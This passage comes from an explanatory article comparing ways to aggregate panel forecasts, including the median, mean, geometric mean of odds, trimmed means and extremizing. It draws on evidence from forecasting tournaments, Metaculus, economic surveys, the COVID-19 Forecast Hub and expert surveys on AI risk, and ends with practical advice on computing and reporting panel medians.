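| 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 30% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The 30% becomes 60% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast, which supplies 30 of the 33.6 percentage points in the sum. It barely changes when the lowest forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.001%. That drop does lower the geometric mean of odds, and a single forecast of 0% would make that aggregate 0%. The geometric mean's breakdown point is therefore as low as the mean's.

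There is a good argument for the mean if exactly one of the five people is right and nobody knows which. Each person then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the chance of the disaster is the average of their forecasts, 6.7%. The argument is similar for models built on incompatible assumptions. The choice of summary matters for decisions because expected loss is proportional to probability. If the disaster would cost $1 billion and a $30 million barrier would prevent it, the mean gives an expected loss of $67 million, and the barrier is worth building. At 1%, the expected loss is $10 million, and the barrier is not worth building. A panel's mean probabilities for a set of outcomes also add up to 100% whenever each member's do.

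The usual argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose the panel learns something that everyone agrees makes the odds of the disaster four times as high. The geometric mean of odds is then 5.1% in either order, but the mean is 15.4% if the members update first and 22.4% if the organiser combines first. Defenders of the mean reply that the person who said 30% expected such evidence more than the others did, so its arrival should raise the weight on that person's forecast. Reweighting the members in that way gives 22.4% in both orders. So this is a reason to prefer the geometric mean only if one thinks the evidence is no guide to who forecasts better.

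The median of an odd panel also passes the test, because multiplying everyone's odds by four does not change their order. It gives 3.9% either way. As with the earthquake estimates, the scale on which people answer does not affect the median. Suppose three engineers put the yearly chance that a dam fails at 0.5%, 1% and 10%, which correspond to average waits of 200, 100 and 10 years. The mean chance is 3.8%, or a wait of 26 years, but the mean of the waits is 103 years. The median chance is 1% and the median wait is 100 years, which are the same forecast. Anyone who uses a mean first has to work out which quantity the decision depends on.

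Whether the median or the mean is the better aggregate depends on why the forecasters disagree, so no general argument can settle the choice. Comparing the accuracy of the two on resolved questions gives better evidence where it exists, but most resolved questions are not about one-in-a-hundred disasters.

### Surveys on AI catastrophe

Expert surveys about AI risk show the same kind of skew, on questions that nobody can score. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

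Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance. "The typical researcher thinks the risk is 5%" fairly describes the middle answer, but it leaves out a large group who are far more worried.

Using the mean instead of the median can reverse a comparison between researchers and language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10.0%, twice the researchers' median, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' mean, however, is almost certainly lower than the researchers' mean of 16.2%. To reach it, the top 5% of models would have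 to average nearly 90%, and every other model would have to be as high as the published median and range allow. The human answers vary far more than the models' do, and their long upper tail raises the human mean but barely affects the human median.

The ratio between two groups' forecasts also depends on whether we compare means or medians. The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a slightly different version of the question before the event. Its mean was 50.5% and its median fell in the 40–60% bin. The midpoint of that bin is ten times the researchers' median, but the audience's mean is only three times the researchers' mean. The audience's mean and median nearly coincide because its answers centre on the middle of the scale, which leaves room for disagreement on both sides. When most answers are near 5%, the others can be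 much higher but only slightly lower, which can pull the mean above the median.

Some newer surveys publish only medians. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polled AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) in May and June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 10% assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, and 2% assuming slow progress.

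According to the post's summary, rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely. That holds for the medians for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the medians are 1% and 0.08%, a ratio of more than twelve. The ratio of the means could be different again, and a government estimating expected deaths would need the means. To find AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the researchers were careful to calculate each expert's own ratio before taking the median, which was 67% under rapid progress. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk gives the same answer here (10% out of 15%), but the two methods can give different answers.

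Medians of small probabilities can also be less stable than they look. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others, in which the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. A median can also stay the same while opinions change. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the researcher surveys of both 2016 and 2022. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so a median can remain at 5% until enough of them move to another round number.

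Neither the median nor the mean corrects for the wording of the question. Karger and colleagues also found that college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

### The dissenter may be right

The main objection to the median in such cases is that the forecaster who gave the outlying estimate may know something the others don't. The person who says 30% may be the only one of the five who has inspected the dam. The median would be the same if that person had said 1.5%, because only the forecast's position in the order counts. When the possible loss is enormous, ignoring the one alarming forecast can be a far worse mistake than building an unnecessary barrier.

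The mean and the median imply very different probabilities that the dissenter is right. The other four forecasts average 0.9%. If the dissenter is right with probability w, and the average of the other four is right otherwise, the chance of the disaster is 30% × w + 0.9% × (1 − w). The mean of 6.7% corresponds to w = 20%, the same weight each of the other forecasters gets. The median of 1% corresponds to w of about 0.3%, or one chance in 300. People who use the median to calculate expected losses are therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that the dissenter is almost certainly wrong.

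Defenders of the median reply that nobody can tell from the number alone whether a 30% forecast comes from an inspection, a misread question or a wish to influence the result. The optimist who says 0.1% may equally be the one with inside knowledge. An organiser who knows that one member is better informed should openly give that member more weight before seeing the forecasts, instead of relying on the mean to do it by accident. If the members can talk after their first forecasts, the dissenter can also explain the 30%, and in a panel of five, convincing two others to say 30% brings the median to 30%.

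I'd expect that reply to work well for small expert panels and poorly for anonymous surveys, where nobody explains anything.

In the researcher survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The worried minority may be better informed, or worried people may spend more time on the subject, and the survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Publishing the mean and a few percentiles beside the median at least lets readers see that the minority exists.

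### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the mean that discards the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe two ways to trim. Symmetric trimming sorts the forecasts and removes the same number from the top and the bottom. Distance trimming removes the forecasts furthest from the panel mean, whichever side they are on.

Symmetric trimming covers the whole range between the two familiar aggregates. Removing nothing gives the mean, and removing everything except the middle gives the median. The breakdown point of a symmetric trimmed mean is the share removed from each end. Its efficiency in large panels, relative to the mean, depends on the tails:

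| Share removed from each end | Breakdown point | Efficiency, normal forecasts | Efficiency, Laplace forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| All but the middle (median) | 50% | 0.64 | 2.00 |

Trimming a tenth of the forecasts from each end before averaging reduces the mean's efficiency by only 6% when the forecasts follow a bell curve, and it protects against a few typing errors. This suits a panel of fifty whose organiser expects one or two careless answers, but it is less suitable when a quarter of the members may have misread the question.

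Distance trimming is flawed because outliers distort the mean it measures from. Take ten forecasts of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 95 and 1,000. Their mean is 111.9, so the forecast of 95 is the closest to it. Removing the four furthest forecasts discards the 1,000 and three sensible ones, and the rest average 18.7. Symmetric trimming, with two forecasts removed from each end, gives 3.3.

On probabilities near 0% or 100%, trimming also makes the aggregate more confident. In an example from Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, 95 students give an event 99% and five give it 50%. The mean is 96.55%, and both kinds of trimming at 10% give 99%. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan call this implicit extremizing, since extremizing means pushing an aggregate away from 50% to correct for underconfidence. It helps if the five students were guessing, but if they had noticed a real problem, trimming removes the only forecasts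 that reflected it.

When forecasts are skewed, a mean trimmed equally at both ends falls between the median and the full mean. For lognormal forecasts with σ = 1.5, trimming a tenth from each end gives a mean about 1.6 times the median, compared with 3.1 times for the full mean. In the rare-event example, removing the highest and lowest forecasts leaves 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which average 1.2%. Using distance trimming to remove one forecast drops the 30% and gives 0.9%, which is below the median. Both methods discard the dissenter's forecast, so neither addresses the objection that the dissenter may be right.

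The code that Steinhardt and Jagadeesan provide rounds the number of discarded forecasts down, so trimming 5% from each end removes no forecasts from a panel of fewer than 20 people. The result is the ordinary mean, with a breakdown point of one forecast.

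## Which aggregate has been more accurate in practice

In tests on questions with known outcomes, the median has usually done slightly better than the plain mean. A few elaborate aggregates have done better than the median, though less dependably.

For yes-or-no questions, much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) reported the team's first large test, in which more than 2,000 people gave probabilities on dozens of questions, such as who would win an election in Russia. Taking a weighted mean and then extremizing it, or pushing it away from 50%, produced the lowest errors. The median was "a close second", ahead of the weighted mean without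 extremizing.

### Why combined probabilities are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give the formula the team used. If p is the aggregate and a sets the strength of the push, the extremized forecast is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. When a is above 1, the forecast moves towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, and when a is below 1, it moves towards 50%. With a = 2.5, for example, 70% becomes 89% and 30% becomes 11%.

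The main reason to extremize is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two analysts both start out giving a coup a 50% chance. One learns that troops have moved towards the capital, and the other learns that the finance minister has fled. Each clue multiplies the odds of a coup by four, so each analyst says 80%. Someone who knew both clues and had reason to think them independent would multiply the odds by four twice and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%. Extremizing with a = 2 gives 94%.

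Each analyst was right to say 80% given only one clue. If both had instead heard about the same troops, 80% would also be right for the pair, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The two forecasts would be the same in either case, so the right value of a depends on how much information the members share.

The other reason applies to the mean but not to the median. Suppose the best possible forecast is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One person gives that forecast, one gives odds three times too high and one gives odds three times too low, so the forecasts are 90%, 96% and 75%. The mean is 87%, because there is less room for error above 90% than below it. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 90%. The mean therefore needs to be moved further from 50% than the median.

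### Tests of extremizing

Baron and colleagues checked this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the tournament. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise on it. They then found the value of a that gave each aggregate the lowest Brier score.

| Forecasters and aggregate | Brier score, no extremizing | Brier score, best a | Best a |
|---|---|---|---|
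| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 0.148 | 2.43 |
| More expert, median | 0.176 | 0.160 | 1.78 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 0.139 | 3.08 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 0.153 | 2.34 |

The median beat the mean by 0.011 or 0.012 without extremizing, but the mean beat the median by 0.012 or 0.014 with extremizing. The less expert half of the forecasters needed stronger extremizing, as one would expect of people who hedge because they know they are missing information.

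These are best-case results for extremizing, because Baron and colleagues chose each a knowing the outcomes of the same 80 questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing hurts accuracy most on such questions. If a panel says 30% and the event happens, moving the forecast to 11% raises the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.80. If the event doesn't happen, the score only falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The move improves the average score only if events the panel puts at 30% happen less than about 20% of the time.

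Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremized the geometric mean of odds instead. On forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, their aggregate did better than several widely used ones. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, it beat both the mean and the median on the Brier score, and the best extremizing exponent *a* was between 1.16 and 3.92. An exponent of 1.16 turns a 70% forecast into 73%, while 3.92 turns it into 97%. The geometric mean of odds also beat the mean and the median on these data without extremizing.

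The way the tournament scored forecasts may have affected these results. It averaged each question's daily Brier scores over the days the question was open, and a question closes early if the event happens. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. If a forecaster says x in the first half and the event happens, the score is (1 − x)². If it doesn't, the forecaster says 0% for the second half, and the average is x²/2. The expected score is then 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.2x², which is 0.168 for an honest 60% but a better 0.150 for 75%.

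This may account for part of the measured benefit of extremizing, but not all of it. By the same arithmetic, the best report for an event with a 20% chance is 33%, which is closer to 50%. The quirk rewards higher probabilities for events that would close a question early, and extremizing would lower many of those probabilities.

### The same contest on Metaculus

Metaculus provides a test with different forecasters and a different scoring system. On 856 resolved yes-or-no questions from the site, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. All three gave more weight to recent forecasts. A run on 847 questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters, produced the same three scores and also tested unweighted and extremized versions.

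| Aggregate | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, unweighted | Logarithmic score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, a = 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.386 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 |

The logarithmic score in the last column is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so lower is again better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Extremizing with a = 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse than the median's.

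Weighting by recency improved every aggregate by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the three plain aggregates. A researcher who compares a weighted median from one source with an unweighted mean from another would therefore mostly be measuring the effect of recency weighting. The geometric mean had an easier test here than it would in many surveys, because these calculations used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so no forecast of 0% could make it zero.

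With a weaker adjustment (a = 1.5), the extremized geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the other aggregates on recent questions. But by the site's own measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, so a value of a fitted to the early years would have made later forecasts too extreme. A fairer procedure is to choose a from the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next ones. Over about 200 recent questions, this procedure was barely distinguishable in accuracy from the median or the plain geometric mean of odds.

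*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* used a theoretical result by Neyman to choose *a* instead of fitting it, and found that this performed well on Metaculus data, although it isn't clear that the theory applies there. Metaculus users could often see the community's forecast before giving their own, so they had more information in common than forecasters who worked alone, and there was less for extremizing to correct.

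*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of four years of tournament data, supports this explanation. It separates the gain from aggregation into less random noise, less systematic bias and better use of information. Among untrained people working alone, the mean's Brier score 30 days before a question resolved was about 0.05 better than a typical individual's. Noise reduction improved the score by 0.07, but averaging also pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded some information, which cancelled 0.02 of that gain.

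Trimming almost eliminated the bias, and so did the median. The 2022 paper nevertheless recommends a probit average over the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. The probit average converts each probability to a position on a bell curve, averages the positions and converts back, which works much like the geometric mean of odds. It corrects most of the pull towards 50% without requiring a choice of how much to trim. Among superforecasters, trimming made a negligible difference. They disagree less widely, so a benchmark built from their forecasts should depend less on the choice of aggregate.

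A Bayesian method performed best overall. It estimates how much of a panel's disagreement comes from noise and how much from different information, and extremizes accordingly. It matched the probit average with five forecasters and improved more than that average as the panel grew. But it did worse than the probit average when almost all the panel's members came from the same team, because teammates had already shared what they knew and the method incorrectly counted some of their remaining noise as private information.

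### Economic surveys and forecasting competitions

For number forecasts, the contest between the median and the mean has been closer still, as the near-tie in the Philadelphia Fed's survey showed.

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, tested the trimmed mean and the Winsorized mean, which replaces the most extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones instead of deleting them. In the earlier example of inflation forecasts of 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.9% and 5.3%, Winsorizing one forecast at each end gives 2.3%, 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.9% and 2.9%, with a mean of 2.56%. Trimming the same two forecasts gives a mean of 2.53%. The plain mean is 3.0% and the median is 2.4%.

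Jose and Winkler found that trimmed and Winsorized means were slightly more accurate than the simple mean and made very large errors less likely, with little difference between the two methods. They suggest trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or Winsorizing 15–45%, and using higher percentages when the forecasts vary more. For someone who publishes one forecast a quarter, the lower risk of a very bad forecast may matter more than the slight gain in average accuracy.

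Simple, robust methods have also done well in forecasting competitions. The M4 competition, held in 2018, asked entrants to forecast 100,000 data series, and its best combination used nine statistical methods. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, dropped the methods that were inaccurate or whose errors closely tracked those of another method. A trimmed mean of the rest did almost as well as the full combination. Removing near-duplicates mattered because errors shared by several methods would otherwise get extra weight in the average.

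A panel organiser can also learn weights from past errors, but this often helps little when members share most of their errors. On the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, however, carefully tuned weights improved on the plain mean by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Such gains need a long record from the same forecasters, which new panels don't have.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

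The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which academic researchers ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had to choose how to aggregate weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from dozens of teams. Each team submitted a set of quantiles, which are numbers that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. The Hub combined the teams' values for each quantile separately to produce an ensemble, the usual word for an aggregate of models.

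At first the Hub averaged the values. In late July 2020 it switched to the median, because a team's model occasionally produced an extreme value, and a single one could spoil the published forecast. The Hub published forecasts for many states every week, so nobody could investigate every odd value by hand.

The Hub's researchers later compared the median with ensembles that gave more weight to teams with good records. They still considered the unweighted median a good choice, because submissions were sometimes inconsistent with the reported data and teams that did well in one phase of the pandemic could do badly in the next. Weighting did help when some teams had been consistently good. The researchers chose the median for its reliability, and an average accuracy gap of a few percent in either direction would not have decided the choice.

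### A few proven forecasters against the crowd

An organiser can change the panel instead of the aggregate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters with a much larger group of ordinary participants on 136 questions from the last year of the IARPA tournaments. The superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier year. Both groups worked in teams, but each person gave a separate forecast. The study's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they need halving for comparison with the scores above.

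| Aggregate | 139 superforecasters | 430 other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Weighted, extremized mean | 0.156 | 0.203 |

The plain mean of the superforecasters was more accurate than the best available aggregate of the larger group. The elaborate aggregate used only the more recent forecasts and weighted people by their records, so that the most accurate counted 13 to 16 times as much as someone of median accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues set its extremizing factors, 1.5 for the ordinary teams and 1.32 for the superforecasters, from earlier years' data, which avoids the hindsight problem in the 80-question test. They also extremized the prices of a prediction market in which 122 other superforecasters traded. A factor of 1.32, also set in advance, improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, while the best factor in hindsight would have given 0.158.

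The size of the superforecaster group made little difference. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain mean scored 0.176, still better than the elaborate aggregate of the larger group.

Metaculus data point the other way. An employee of the site recalculated its Community Prediction on 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters, using only the 5 to 30 users who had the best reputation scores before the question opened. These users never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The top five did worse than all the other users combined. Top groups of 20 or more beat the remaining users, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

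Removing the users with the worst reputations did not help either. Metaculus's algorithm, which weights people by their record and also extremizes, did better than the Community Prediction in most comparisons. So past performance was informative, but excluding users below a cutoff was a poor way to use it.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Metaculus scored forecasts over a question's whole life, and a large crowd is likely to include someone who has just read the news, while ten good forecasters may not update their forecasts. Reputation on Metaculus was also a rough measure of skill, because it depended on participation as well as accuracy and new users started slightly below zero. The tournament's superforecasters were selected much more strictly and then worked in teams with other superforecasters. Group size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since two dozen superforecasters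 beat hundreds of others.

Organisers can also select forecasters before any outcomes are known. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored people by comparing their forecasts with those of other members across many questions. They kept the top 10% on each question, or ten people if that was more, and took either the mean or an extremized geometric mean of odds. On 14 sets of human forecasts, this was more accurate than four existing aggregates that used everyone, including the plain mean and the extremized geometric mean of odds with a = 2. Each of the four did well on some data sets but not all. The four did not include the median. Scoring people against their peers can't reveal an error that most of the peers share.

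### How large the differences were

Most of the differences between aggregates are small. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the best and worst of the three plain aggregates on Metaculus differed by 0.006, and the median and mean differed by 0.001. Missing the true probability by about 8 percentage points on every question would worsen a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.006, and missing it by about 3 points would worsen it by 0.001. The superforecasters' plain mean and the larger group's differed by 0.031, which corresponds to a miss of about 18 points.

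The median's advantage over the mean was largest for untrained or careless panels, and for forecasts that nobody checked before publication. It shrank to almost nothing for superforecasters and the Philadelphia Fed's economists. The geometric mean of odds did better than the median on large panels whose probabilities stayed between 1% and 99%. Extremizing helped most when people worked separately and knew different things, provided that past questions from the same panel were available to set its strength. For a panel that shares its information or has no past questions to draw on, the plain median is safer, though it probably worsens the Brier score by a few thousandths of a point.

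## How to compute and report a panel median

Computing a panel median takes one line of code. Deciding which forecasts to include is harder, and can matter more than the choice between the median and the mean. Most mistakes leave signs in the published numbers, so a reader who knows the steps can often spot them.

### Fix the rule before any question resolves

The organiser should write down the aggregate, the weights and the exclusions before anyone knows the outcomes. On the 847 Metaculus questions, eight versions of the same crowd's forecast had Brier scores from 0.115 to 0.138. An AI that scored 0.125 would lose to the four recency-weighted versions and beat the four unweighted ones, so a researcher who saw the scores first could choose whether the AI won. It is a warning sign if a paper uses an unusual aggregate without stating when it was chosen.

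*Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a course project whose organisers registered their aggregates in advance. They also planned a version that gave more weight to students with better scores, but later dropped it as unnecessary. They said so in the paper, which is the right way to handle a change of plan.

Past accuracy is a weak reason to prefer one aggregate over another for new questions. Mboup and Wurtzel (2018), in *Battle of the Forecasts*, ran 420 tests of whether the mean or the median of the Philadelphia Fed's survey had smaller squared errors. The mean was significantly better in 69 tests and the median in 25, and the differences were nearly always small. For housing starts (the number of homes on which building begins), the mean was better in all four significant tests for 1968–1990, but the median was better in all six for 1991–2016. The bank kept the median for every series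 because the median guards against typing errors and extreme forecasts.

### Decide whose forecasts count

In few panels does every member answer every question. The usual rule is to take the median of the forecasts that members did submit, as Metaculus does when it combines a team's forecasts. A common error is to count blanks in a spreadsheet as zeros. If three of five members say 60%, 80% and 90%, the median is 80%, but counting the two blanks as zeros lowers it to 60%. One sign of this error is that the number of forecasts equals the size of the panel on every question.

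Even with the blanks left out, the median can change because people join or leave the panel. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters over five days. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The median goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although nobody has changed their forecast. Anyone reporting a trend should also compute it for only the people who answered both times.

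Each person should count once. If a data file holds every update, the most active members are counted several times unless the organiser keeps only each member's latest forecast. Having more forecasts than forecasters is a sign of this problem. The organiser also has to decide whether to include bots, which Metaculus leaves out of its aggregates by default.

Analysts should not delete odd-looking forecasts by hand once they know the outcomes. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* describes a better approach, in which staff check each panelist's answers for consistency and contact the panelist if something looks wrong.

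### Deal with outdated forecasts

The simplest solution is a short deadline. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bank sends out its questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of GDP for the previous quarter, and panelists have about ten days to reply. They all start from the same data, and no answer is more than about ten days old at the deadline.

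Metaculus questions can stay open for years, so the site gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. Forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction on a yes-or-no question is the weighted median, the value at which the weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half their total.

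Here are five forecasts, listed from oldest to newest:

| Forecast | n | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2.72 |
| 40% | 2 | 4.11 |
| 35% | 3 | 5.65 |
| 60% | 4 | 7.39 |
| 70% | 5 | 9.36 |

The weights add up to 29.2, so half is 14.6. The lowest forecasts, 30%, 35% and 40%, have a combined weight of 12.5. Adding the 60% forecast brings the total to 19.9, which is past 14.6, so the weighted median is 60%. The ordinary median is 40%.

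In a panel of 100, the newest 13 forecasts hold just over half the weight. Suppose all 100 people say 20%, and then news breaks that makes 80% the sensible forecast. The weighted median moves to 80% after 13 people have updated, while an ordinary median gets there only after 51 have. A median that hardly moves after major news is a sign of outdated forecasts. But the weights also make the median less robust, because 13 careless or dishonest late forecasts can move it to any value.

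The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so they stay the same if nobody updates for a year. To address this, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster confirms it or has changed the setting.

Other methods keep only the newest 20% of forecasts, or look for the moment when opinion shifted. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) takes a median in which each forecast is weighted by the estimated probability that the crowd's last real shift came before it. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the forecasts shifted in early August, so later forecasts got weights of 0.8 to 1.0 and earlier ones less than 0.25. The method did better than standard ones on 650 Metaculus questions. It is most useful when forecasts arrive over months, and a panel that answers within one week doesn't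 need it.

### Yes-or-no questions

For a yes-or-no question, the organiser takes the median of the probabilities. If the panel has an even number of forecasters, some database functions return the lower of the two middle values instead of their midpoint. This is a common reason two analysts get different medians from the same file.

When a panel is split into two equal camps, one new answer can change the median a lot. If four people say 10% and four say 90%, the median is 50%, and a ninth person who joins either camp moves it to 10% or 90%. If the event happens, the panel's Brier score is 0.25 with eight members and 0.81 or 0.01 with nine. On a short list of questions, that one person could decide whether an AI beats the panel.

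All eight members are fairly confident, so the 50% median does not mean that the panel is unsure. A median can mislead in this way when no forecasts are near it. The organiser should still apply the rule chosen in advance, but should also show the individual forecasts beside the median.

### Questions with several options

When a question has three or more possible answers, the median for each option comes from a different ordering of the panel, so the medians need not add up to 100%. Suppose three people forecast which of three candidates will win:

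| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 2 | 25% | 65% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 25% | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| Normalized median | 38.5% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Mean | 38.3% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 100% |

Dividing each median by the total of the medians, here 65%, normalizes them. Metaculus does this for multiple-choice questions. Scoring the raw medians is an error, and the total in the last column makes it easy to spot. The raw medians here would do badly on a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual winner. The total can also exceed 100%. If one person splits the chances equally between A and B, another between A and C, and a third between B and C, every median is 50%. The raw medians would then earn the score of a 50% forecast whoever won,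 although the normalized figure is 33%.

Normalizing medians can distort a forecast that everyone agrees on. Suppose there are four candidates, and each of three people gives a different candidate 70% and the other three 10% each. All four medians are 10%, so normalizing raises each to 25%, even for the fourth candidate, to whom all three people gave 10%. The means would be 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%.

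The Philadelphia Fed's panelists spread probability over ranges, such as growth of 1.5% to 2.4%, and the bank publishes the mean probability for each range. These means need no adjustment because they already sum to 100%. I expect the mean to be the safer choice for questions with many options and strong disagreement.

### Forecasts that are whole distributions

Some panels forecast a number by giving full probability distributions or sets of quantiles. An organiser can combine these in two main ways. One is to average the panel's probabilities for each range of outcomes. The other is to take the mean or median of each quantile separately, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did.

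Suppose three people forecast inflation with bell curves centred on 2%, 3% and 7%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Method | Middle of the result | 80% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the distributions | 3.3% | 1.3% to 7.5% | 2.4 |
| Mean of each quantile | 4.0% | 2.7% to 5.3% | 1.0 |
| Median of each quantile | 3.0% | 1.7% to 4.3% | 1.0 |

The first interval is more than twice as wide as the others. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, averaging distributions adds the panel's disagreement about the centre to each person's own uncertainty. Here each person's bell curve has a variance of 1, and the spread of the three centres adds 4.7. According to *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging distributions, and the variance is never larger.

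The shapes differ too. The averaged distribution has one peak between 2% and 3% and another near 7%. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same two-peaked result for a pair of bell curves. Averaging the curves' quantiles instead gives a single peak, which can fall between the two forecasts, where neither forecaster expected the outcome to be.

The median of each quantile does not depend on how far the 7% forecast is from the others. *Learning to forecast* used it because it resists outliers in this way. For a panel with an odd number of forecasts, taking the median of the quantiles gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities that the outcome will be below each value, because both depend only on the order of the forecasts. The choice between combining quantiles and combining probabilities therefore affects the mean but not the median of such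 a panel.

The wide distribution better reflects the uncertainty if the panel's members hold rival theories and one of them is right, while the narrow one is better if they mostly agree and one has made a mistake. Past questions can help to decide between them, because about 80% of outcomes should fall within the 80% intervals. If far fewer do, that is a sign that the combined distributions are too narrow, and if nearly all do, that they are too wide.

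The Metaculus Community Prediction is a median only for yes-or-no questions, though people often call it a median for all questions. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the forecasters' distributions. Its bot tournaments use the same default rules without the recency weights. An AI that submits the median of its own quantiles on numeric questions will usually look more confident than the crowd, partly because averaging distributions tends to produce a wider spread than taking the median of quantiles.

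### Quantities calculated from other forecasts

The median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose three people forecast a company's sales in the north as 10, 20 and 30, and in the south as 50, 10 and 20. Both medians are 20, so they add up to 40. But the three people's totals are 60, 30 and 50, so the median total is 50. The organiser should calculate each person's total first and then take the median. If published medians add up exactly, someone may have added the medians instead.

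The Philadelphia Fed's survey uses both orders. For the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, it calculates each panelist's gap and then takes the median. For growth in GDP and several other quantities, it takes the median forecast of the level in each quarter and reports the growth between those medians. Here is a made-up example in which the two orders disagree badly:

| | This quarter | Next quarter | Growth |
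|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 98 | 105 | 7.1% |
| Panelist 2 | 100 | 101 | 1.0% |
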